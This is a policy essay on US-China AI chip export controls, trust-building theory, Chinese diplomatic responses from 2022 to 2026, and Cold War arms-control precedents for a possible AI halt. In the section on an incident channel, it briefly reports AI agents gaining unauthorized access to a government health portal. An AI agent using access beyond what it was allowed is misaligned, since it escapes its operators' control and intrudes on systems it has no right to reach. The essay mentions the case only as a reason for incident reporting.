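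McGuire's maximum pressure approach fits the deterrence model, while critics of the controls have the spiral model in mind. If the critics are right, China races harder each time the controls tighten, whereas if McGuire is right, it does so each time they ease. China's retaliatory restrictions on rare earths don't show which model is correct, since either a frightened or an ambitious government might have imposed them. Jervis also points out in *Deterrence and Perception* that threats can misfire because one side sees as a reward what the other means as a punishment. Beijing rations H200s partly to protect Chinese chipmakers, so it may mind losing American chips less than McGuire assumes.

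The restrictions that the United States and China exchanged in 2025 seem to have been bargaining moves more than a spiral of mutual fear. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China answered American tariffs and export controls with controls that affected every country. Washington then restricted chip-design software and ethane, a raw material with no clear relevance to national security, and suspended licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS describes the measures on both sides as bargaining chips, and the two governments soon traded some of them away, which would have been harder if they had acted out of fear. The episode may still have damaged trust, because restricting ethane to win a trade dispute makes Washington's security reasons for restricting chips less believable.

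Beijing may also be afraid without misunderstanding American intentions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish spirals of hostility driven by misperception from tragic spirals, which come from the competition for security itself. A large American lead in military AI would make China less safe even if Washington never meant to use it. In that case, limits on both countries' AI would help, but better explanations of American intentions would not.

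### Trust as an estimate

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a government's estimate of the probability that its rival is a security seeker, which would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The alternative is that the rival is an expansionist, which would rather exploit cooperation. Friendly words do not change the estimate, because an expansionist would say them too. Only costly signals change it, because these are acts that an expansionist would be less willing to take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) concludes that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

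In the model in Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), a security seeker gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the rival exploits it. An expansionist gets 2 for exploiting and 1 for mutual cooperation. A security seeker that chooses only once therefore cooperates only if its trust is above 50 percent.

Kydd's way out of lower trust is to start with a smaller issue. Let t be each side's initial trust, below one half. With these payoffs, cooperating on the smaller issue proves good faith if its stakes, as a share of the main issue's, lie between:

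2t and 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

If the smaller issue is worth less than that range, an expansionist would cooperate too, in order to cheat later on the main one, and if it is worth more, even a security seeker would not take the risk. When trust is one in three, the smaller issue can be worth from 67 to 200 percent of the main one. When trust is one in ten, the range is only 20 to 25 percent. Distrust therefore shrinks the first step that two governments can take and leaves them less room to misjudge its size. In theory a suitable step always exists, and Kydd insists that security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start.

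Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums. Each player knew their own type and the odds that their partner was a security seeker. Cooperation revealed more about a partner's type when the stakes were higher. Security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. But when the initial odds of facing a security seeker were one in three, pairs of security seekers still ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at the intermediate stakes where reassurance should work best. Unlike the players, governments can talk and take many small steps, but they have no agreed payoffs and never learn the true starting odds, so it is hard to say whether they would do better.

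### Why a halt could look like a trap

The controls reduce Chinese trust, in Kydd's sense, if Beijing thinks an expansionist United States was more likely to impose them than a security-seeking one. Suppose Beijing initially thought the two equally likely, was sure that an expansionist would impose controls, and thought a security seeker 60 percent likely to do so. Its trust would fall from 50 to 38 percent once Washington imposed them. If Beijing thought a security seeker only 20 percent likely to impose controls for the reasons officials gave, its trust would fall to 17 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the justification for the controls matters as well as the harm they cause.

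Washington gave two kinds of reason for the controls. A state seeking only security might ban chip sales to weapons laboratories. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead is harder to reconcile with limited aims, as is Greer's wish to stay ahead in the race for superintelligence. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing described the lead Sullivan wanted as covering AI as well as chips.

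A halt to all new training would freeze the American lead. If Washington proposed one, Beijing could conclude that the controls had preserved the gap and that the halt would make it permanent. Some American proposals encourage this reading. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. Amodei was writing about slowing development, but a Chinese official could reasonably expect the same condition in an American offer to halt.

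*alesziegler's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that China is unlikely to accept permanently weaker AI than the United States. China's official history holds that foreign powers exploited the country for a century because it was technologically backward, and its leaders are determined not to let that happen again. They also expect to catch up. An agreement would therefore need to set the same limit on both countries' AI, so the United States would have to either wait for China to catch up or give up capabilities it already has. The export controls make such a deal harder for both governments because they antagonise Beijing and increase the lead that Washington would have to give up.

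The worked example supports the point about Washington, but whether the point about Beijing holds depends on the terms of the agreement. An equal limit on training compute, set high enough for China to match current American models, would let China close the gap. Even a ban that froze the gap might be better for Beijing than a race in which the gap kept growing.

Amodei faced a related charge over an earlier essay, a 19,000-word warning about AI published in January 2026, in which he urged democracies to form an "entente" and develop powerful AI before autocracies do. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, objects that he never discusses the security dilemma and argues that he makes an arms race more likely by treating China as an enemy. It also points out that a government can repress its own people without threatening other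 countries, so the question about China should be whether it is aggressive abroad.

That distinction is useful because Kydd's two types differ in their foreign aims. But Current Affairs also calls the United States far more aggressive than China. If that is true, Beijing's fear is justified and the two countries are not in a security dilemma, which involves states with limited aims. Costly signals could not reassure Beijing about an expansionist United States. The magazine's evidence for China's good faith includes Beijing's warnings against a Cold War mentality, but an expansionist state could issue the same warnings.

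Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, is less sympathetic to China and agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window" and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

### Whether easing would buy trust back

Soon after Trump allowed H200 sales, the same forum poster had started an argument by tentatively suggesting that easing the controls might be good for humanity. The poster reasoned that if superintelligence is near, the world needs an immediate international pause, and the United States and China should avoid hostile acts that would make a pause harder to agree on.

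Someone who works on export control policy replied that China will agree to a pause only if it would otherwise be losing the race. If Washington gave China equal compute first, Beijing would have no reason to sign. Countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before it. They added that the controls had already done most of their diplomatic damage, so easing them would give away the advantage without winning Beijing's forgiveness.

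The poster answered that a deal needs both leverage and trust. The United States has plenty of leverage over China even without the controls, but China has little trust in American intentions. Never committing a hostile act is best for trust, but ending one is still better than continuing it. Relations between the two countries were terrible during the Korean War, but by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

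Kydd's theory partly supports the claim that the controls have already done their damage to Beijing's trust. Beijing learns nothing new from an act it has long expected, so keeping the 2022 controls probably reduces its trust little further. This reasoning does not cover new restrictions, such as the November 2026 rule on rented chips. It also would not cover controls that outlasted a halt, because Beijing would then learn that their purpose had never been safety.

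Easing the controls can restore China's trust only if an expansionist US government would have been less willing to ease them. The H200 decision does not meet that condition. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defends the decision partly because strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's biggest chip market, and Washington also took a quarter of the revenue. An expansionist government might well have made the same bargain. Beijing may have learned more about its own leverage than about American aims from the H20 reversal, which Rhodium Group attributed partly to Chinese pressure.

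People may also discount conciliatory acts more than they should. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that people took other states' aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted their conciliatory ones. If Chinese officials react the same way, easing the controls would regain less trust than imposing them lost. That fits both the poster's claim that trust would partly recover and the reply that it would recover too little to justify easing. The trade example shows that trust can return, but the recovery took decades, and American leverage from chips may last only a few years.

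The point about treaties is a strong argument against lifting all the controls in advance, but a much weaker one against a small first step. Kydd's theory supports such a step, and the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the idea into a strategy for the Cold War. The poster also proposed that Washington first offer China an international framework and, if China refused, impose controls explicitly for that reason, much as the US tied sanctions on Russia to the invasion of Ukraine. It is too late to do this with the 2022 controls, but Washington could still attach such a condition to new ones.

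Another participant thought a cooperative pause was unlikely whatever Washington did, and valued the controls because they would give American developers time to spend on safety. Someone with that view can admit that the controls damage trust and still support them. The newsletter post *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, by a supporter who works on the controls, concedes that containing China hampers engagement in some ways but says the two are compatible.

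### Which claims could be tested

Chinese officials linked the old controls to AI safety in the 2024 talks but not in the September 2026 talks. This fits the claim that those controls no longer do much damage to trust, because Beijing may have come to terms with them, but it may also simply have needed American chips less by then. The two governments' planned exchange of methods for testing models should give better evidence, because Washington announced the rule on rented chips after Bessent had said he expected the exchange. If the exchange goes ahead on schedule, the new rule did little damage to that channel.

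To test whether easing restores trust, Washington would have to give something up without earning revenue from it. It could, for example, let Chinese officials inspect one American data centre without asking for anything in return. If Beijing opened a comparable site within a few months, that would support the spiral model and Kydd's hopes for small steps. If Beijing accepted the visit and only demanded more, the deterrence model would look stronger. Researchers could also repeat Kim's experiment with Chinese foreign-policy analysts, whose reactions matter more here than the American public's.

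Unofficial talks could test whether Beijing objects to halting while it is behind or to halting at all. American participants could describe one agreement that freezes both countries' models at their current level and another that sets the same ceiling for both, with room for China to advance to it. If their Chinese counterparts rejected only the freeze, the American lead would be the obstacle. If they rejected both, removing the controls would probably not be enough to win agreement. The claim that the United States already has plenty of leverage is harder to test, because Washington has never asked Beijing to accept a halt in return for anything.

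## What Chinese officials have said and done

The United States has not asked China for a halt, so there is no Chinese answer to examine. But since October 2022 Beijing has repeatedly had to decide how to respond to the controls and whether to discuss AI with the United States. Some observers conclude that the controls block cooperation. If they are right, Beijing should offer less cooperation after each tightening. Others think that Beijing complains about the controls but cooperates when that serves its interests. In that case, its cooperation should depend on how much China would have to give up under each agreement.

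### Complaints and agreements, 2022 to 2024

Chinese officials treated the October 2022 rules as a direct attack on the country's technological and economic rise, according to The Korea Times, and Xi regularly raised them in his talks with Biden. Washington tightened the rules on October 17, 2023. Fifteen days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, China endorsed an international declaration on AI safety.

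Two weeks later, Xi met Biden in California and complained about the controls. Biden replied that the United States would not supply technology that China could use against American forces, a White House official told reporters. Folha de S.Paulo, a Brazilian newspaper, reported without naming a source that Beijing thought a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command might hold off new chip restrictions for a time. The two leaders said they were not ready to make a joint statement on the subject, but they agreed to open an official dialogue on AI.

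The dialogue met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. China's version, a chronology by the state broadcaster CCTV that appears in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) on the regional Chinese news site 水母网, lists AI's technical risks and global governance as topics and does not mention chips. But former Biden officials remember Chinese diplomats tying progress on safety to the removal of the controls. Both accounts can be true. CCTV was writing just after a friendly summit and had little reason to bring up an old dispute, while the American officials had some reason to blame Beijing for the dialogue not meeting again under Biden.

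In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The US chip controls were in force at the time, so they did not prevent all cooperation. But the agreement did not require either country to give up compute or admit inspectors, and presumably neither wanted to let a machine decide whether to launch. If Beijing hoped the agreement would delay new restrictions, it was disappointed when Washington widened the controls that December.

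### Retaliation and stock phrases

China responded to the December 2024 controls with its own export ban. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) gives the dates of the main measures up to the Busan truce, and UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) describes the latest measure.

| Date | Chinese measure | What had happened shortly before |
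|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports to the US of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Biden widened the curbs on chips and chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earth elements | Trump announced tariffs on most of the world |
| October 2025 | Broader rare earth controls | BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies |
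| November 2026 | Export licences for certain robots, parts and robot software, from December 29 | BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad |

Only the first of these was a direct response to chip controls. China imposed the April 2025 measure in response to tariffs. Its commerce ministry justified the robot licences on national security grounds and did not call them retaliation. The licences could equally be a response to the July 2026 American ban on foreign humanoid robots, or be unrelated to both the ban and the chip controls.

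The measures give Beijing leverage of its own. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A set of actuators, the parts that move a humanoid robot's joints, cost about $22,000 in China in 2025 and an average of $58,000 elsewhere.

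Chinese officials have responded to different US chip controls in much the same words. When the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, which would have governed chip sales to most of the world, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Washington had stretched the concept of national security and misused export controls to suppress China. In May, BIS warned that using one company's products, Huawei's Ascend AI chips, could violate US rules. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, made the same charges and added that China "will never accept it", according to People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025). The commerce ministry's He Yongqian repeated them in June 2026, after Washington moved to close loopholes in the chip rules, as Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported.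 Since the wording hardly changes with the measure, it is a poor guide to how much a given measure hurts China or whether Beijing would abandon a negotiation over it.

Guo did say more about the diffusion rule. According to SHINE's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*, he called American AI policy a "stumbling block" for other countries and said that AI should not be a game for wealthy nations. He contrasted it with China's own diplomacy, citing its Global AI Governance Initiative, a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity building, and a group of countries that China had assembled to promote it. Capacity building, which means helping poorer countries acquire and use AI, wins China friends among governments that the diffusion rule would have put in a lower tier, but it shows little about whether Beijing would limit its own developers. In Kydd's terms,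 these proposals are weak signals, because a government that wanted to dominate AI could make them too.

### Three weeks in September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue. By early September, journalists were asking when it would begin. On September 7, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the two sides were keeping in contact about AI, according to the Xinhua dispatch *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026). The dispatch gave no further detail.

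The next day, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*. In his September 12 essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei also urged Washington to keep denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

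Both Chinese ministries attacked the essay. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". These replies object to what accompanied the idea of slowing down, and leave open what Beijing thinks of the idea itself.

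Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, objected that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead, even though he accepts that pacing would eventually need Chinese cooperation. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people claim AI will decide a country's security and even the fate of civilisation, the companies that build it become "strategic infrastructure". On that view, a Chinese official has no reason to distinguish Anthropic's proposals from Washington's.

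A state newspaper chose these three, so their agreement is not evidence that Chinese experts in general agree. That selection doesn't weaken Xiang's objection, though, and an analyst outside China has raised it too. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, asked, if the United States wants Chinese help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

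The agreements so far give a partial answer. Two governments can promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, warn each other of accidents or compare ways of testing models without needing more chips. A halt, by contrast, would limit the large training runs that the controls already make harder for China, and Beijing would want to know what it would get for giving up something Washington was already trying to take away.

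Eight days after Amodei's essay, He Lifeng and Bessent talked for eight hours at JPMorgan's New York headquarters, according to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese writer Wang Zhiyuan. They discussed AI as part of the trade negotiations, and the Chinese side called the exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive", China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. By September 26 both governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese text uses "AI" where the White House wrote "SI".

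Beijing denounced a chief executive's essay and a joint advisory from American security agencies, then within two weeks agreed to everything on AI that the summit produced. Wang observes that the Chinese side took part as usual despite the distillation charges. He thinks the two governments deliberately kept the chip controls out of the arrangement so that the hotline would deal with accidents and not with AI competition.

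The Chinese foreign ministry's list of eight summit results did not mention export controls or even include the usual references to American technology restrictions. Kyle Chan found this strange, given how often Xi had raised the subject with Biden. Triolo thinks that neither government can admit to progress on the controls, because powerful groups at home would see it as a concession. Governments choose what to include in a readout, so the omission does not show whether Xi raised chips in private. China had not dropped the complaint. On the day the list came out, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI.

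### What the incident channel would require

An incident channel would do much less than inspections, but it would require each government to give the other unflattering information about its own AI systems. Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents did with an Australian government health portal. According to VOA's account of his views, each government would first have to make its own AI companies disclose serious incidents. The two sides could then settle the threshold above which one must tell the other, and would probably need technical staff for the work.

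Setting the threshold is the hard part. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Wang reports that the two sides have not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. He writes that China insists on reciprocity because it does not want Washington to define the term alone. A verified halt would raise the same dispute over what counts as a violation, with far more at stake.

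It's unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it had begun to operate. Wang, writing a week before CCTV's programme, called it a concept. On November 10 Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

Wang traces the channel to a near miss at sea. In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. CNN revealed the episode on September 18, two days before the New York talks. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and Rudd says they had agreed on the channel in principle in May, so the idea cannot have come from the CNN report. But because the ship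 was Chinese, the episode shows why Beijing might want such a channel whatever its view on chips.

### Threats and hospitality in November

The American government kept adding restrictions after the September summit. In October it told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China's commerce ministry "resolutely" opposed the move, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

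The rule on renting chips abroad came six days later. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry likewise said it departed from the consensus between the two presidents. These statements were more pointed than the stock phrases because they accused Washington of breaking its word. Neither ministry said which understanding the rule had broken.

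Chen Hong, who directs an institute of country and regional studies at East China Normal University in Shanghai, gave a different explanation in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He said the rule was hasty and driven by domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. If officials in Beijing agree with him, they learned a good deal from the rule about whether a president's promise binds his own government, but little about whether American aims are limited. Washington's problem would then be more to convince Beijing that it will keep its promises than that its aims are limited, and friendlier gestures by Trump would do little to solve it.

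The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The readout again did not mention chips. Xi said that disagreements the two countries could not resolve at once should be "managed constructively", which the newspaper took as a veiled reference to the new rule.

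Accounts of what the leaders agreed on AI get vaguer from one source to the next. Bessent described a shared view that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua attributed to Xi only the general aim of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, as a comparison in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. He told NBC that they favoured at least minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The claim that Shenzhen was a step towards a halt therefore relies on Trump's impression of a conversation.

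The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27 and prepared it within their trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. A tariff dispute could therefore interrupt the AI dialogue, and the trade truce expires in January.

Beijing threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Triolo had predicted in September that China would answer any new control with wider restrictions on rare earths. Instead, five days after the rule took effect, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think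 tank, told VOA that the extension lasts only two months and that China has kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military.

It is too early to tell whether the threat is empty. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain licences. The mineral suspension ends on January 27, before the rule has had its full effect. Beijing can therefore wait to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and whether Congress adds new curbs, before responding. On November 25 Washington also announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, so if Beijing lets the suspension lapse, it may be hard to tell whether the rule or the tariff was the reason.

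### Whether the controls block cooperation

Most of this record fits the view that Beijing complains about the controls but cooperates when that serves its interests. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration fifteen days after the US tightened the controls, and welcomed Trump to Shenzhen two days after another tightening. It made the nuclear pledge while every control was in place. When it wanted to punish Washington, it restricted minerals and did not disrupt the AI talks. It does break off talks in other disputes, however, as it did with nuclear arms-control talks in 2024.

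The best evidence that the export controls held up talks is the timing. Chinese officials tied AI safety to chips in Geneva in May 2024, and the next official exchange on AI came more than two years later, after Washington had eased the H200 rules. But those two years also included an American election, a new administration with little interest in AI safety agreements, and a trade war, any of which could have stopped the talks. Neither government has published a record of the Geneva meeting that would show how firmly the Chinese side insisted on the link.

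Bletchley, Lima, the incident channel and the Shenzhen pledges all left China and the United States free to train any model they could. Beijing has never had to choose between an agreement that constrained its AI and the hope of catching up, so its willingness to sign undemanding agreements while under chip controls is weak evidence about whether it would sign a demanding one. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, recommended starting with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips, partly to build mutual trust. That is Kydd's method, but farm sales are probably too small a stake to prove anything about a halt.

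Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve AI talks, but still considers a grand bargain or an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be near the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither man relies on Beijing's statements about the controls. Chinese public statements would be much the same whether Xi privately feared losing control of AI or regarded the subject as an American pretext, and they do not show what he would accept in exchange for a limit on training.

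A third possibility is that Beijing cooperates on AI partly to head off further controls. Folha reported that motive in 2023, and Triolo believed that Chinese officials had probably sought assurances against new controls at the September 2026 summit. If so, the controls give Washington some leverage, but it has used that leverage badly. Wider chip curbs came in December 2024, a month after the nuclear pledge, and the rule on rented chips came in November 2026, two months after the incident channel. Both moves would have weakened the case of any Chinese official who had argued that cooperating on AI would bring some relief from the controls.

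## Pressure and restraint in US–Soviet arms control

Unlike China with AI, the Soviet Union had to choose between accepting binding limits on its nuclear weapons and hoping to catch up, and it sometimes accepted the limits. Supporters of pressure credit the 1972 treaty on missile defence and the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles to American weapons programmes that worried Moscow. Critics cite 1963 and 1991, when American presidents showed restraint and Moscow followed.

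### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a plan for interceptor missiles at 12 sites. Its official purpose was to defend against accidental Soviet launches and any small Chinese attack, and some sites would protect American long-range missiles in their silos. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified documents on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), reports that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also saw Safeguard as a bargaining chip. They hoped Moscow would limit its offensive missiles to stop the US from building a defence against them.

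The threat depended on Congress. In 1970 the State Department warned that if Congress refused to expand Safeguard, the Soviet incentive to negotiate "might be reduced almost to the vanishing point". On August 12 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to keep $322.2 million for additional sites, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *NIXON WINS* (1970) that the administration had called approval a necessary bargaining point in the talks.

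In April 1970 the United States offered to let each country defend only its capital against missiles. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped him get more missile-defense sites from Congress. The Soviets liked the idea, and Nixon backed away from the offer. In March 1971 his negotiators proposed four American sites to one Soviet site, then three to one, then two to one. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles, but he had asked Congress for them and thought they put pressure on Moscow.

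The 1972 treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. The two governments also signed a temporary freeze on offensive missiles, which is the best evidence that Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip. In December 1970 Moscow had proposed negotiating an agreement on missile defence first and leaving offensive weapons until later, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. In May 1971 it agreed to negotiate both at once. Deputy Defense Secretary Kenneth Rush later called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*.

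Moscow, however, had its own reasons to limit missile defences. The Soviets had already concluded that a race in them was against their interests, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. By August 1970 they had scaled back the system around Moscow, probably because a large attack could overwhelm it. Safeguard was also a weak threat. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), American officials' notes on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), states that the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances". Kissinger's staff had estimated that four sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence. Safeguard probably helped Washington get the freeze, but Moscow would have accepted limits on missile defence without it.

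The episode started a long argument about bargaining chips, which Bresler and Gray (1977) took up in *The bargaining chip and SALT*. In 1982 a participant in the arms talks attacked the idea in *The bargaining chip theory*, published in The Christian Science Monitor. During the decade of SALT, he wrote, supporters of virtually every new strategic weapon had called it a bargaining chip, and the United States had then deployed all of them in quantity except missile defence, the programme that Congress and the public had most strongly opposed. The United States was planning to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles.

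This suggests that governments trade away the weapons they value least. The chip export controls partly fit this pattern. Washington has traded the affiliates rule and eased the H20 ban, but it refuses to discuss the most advanced chips, which China would presumably most want in return for a halt.

### Pershing missiles and the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, an accurate mobile missile with several warheads that could reach Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe (NATO 1979). At the same time it offered to negotiate equal and verifiable limits on both sides' missiles, and said it would review its own needs in light of the results. This "dual-track decision" came much closer than Safeguard to Schelling's combination of a threat and a promise, because Moscow knew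 both what NATO would do and how to change it.

Reagan later proposed the "zero option", under which both countries would give up these missiles entirely. Moscow refused. When the American missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired", according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. Moscow offered nothing new and prepared for a long confrontation.

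Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Both countries agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles of this class, and the Soviets gave up far more of them. The treaty also introduced new forms of verification, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

Gorbachev called the Pershings "a gun pressed to our temple". In February 1987 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, that Western Europe would not agree to remove them without Soviet cuts. If NATO had not deployed them, it would have had much less to offer in return for the removal of the SS-20s.

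Other changes made Gorbachev willing to concede so much. Soviet war plans had assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day through Europe. Studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Soviet generals had therefore begun to doubt the value of nuclear war in Europe well before NATO's decision. Gorbachev also thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. In 1983, under Yuri Andropov, the Soviets had responded to the same missiles by walking out of talks, so pressure alone does not explain the treaty.

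According to McGuire, leading Chinese strategists argue that Soviet concessions in arms control weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Some people in Beijing therefore probably see a warning in a treaty that supporters of pressure cite as a success.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983, Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years. According to Reagan's account in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Gorbachev insisted on a single package that would confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

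SDI had therefore produced the kind of offer that supporters of pressure hope for, and Reagan turned it down because he wanted SDI for its own sake. A US president who thought the lead in AI would decide the future might likewise refuse to give up chip controls for a halt.

Gorbachev at first wanted to use the SS-20s as a bargaining chip against SDI. "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI," he told the Politburo in February, according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, doubted that Washington would accept a comprehensive settlement and suggested dealing with the SS-20s separately. Gorbachev agreed by the end of the meeting, partly to make up for the bad publicity from renewed Soviet nuclear tests. The treaty followed within ten months, without any American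 concession on SDI.

The link to SDI had delayed an agreement on medium-range missiles, which suggests that a halt might be easier to negotiate separately from chips. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of three early attempts at US–Soviet nuclear cooperation, also advises governments to separate areas of possible cooperation from other disputes. But linking missile defence to offensive missiles had worked for Nixon. A link probably helps when each government wants the other's concession and is willing to make its own.

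### Kennedy's test suspension and the withdrawals of 1991

Osgood, whose strategy resembles Kydd's first step, thought the Cold War worked much like a spiral. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports that he told students at Harvard that every move brought a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". But the two sides also copied friendly moves. When the Soviets made a concession over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and Kennedy confirmed that U-2 spy flights had stopped, each country's press markedly changed how it portrayed the other.

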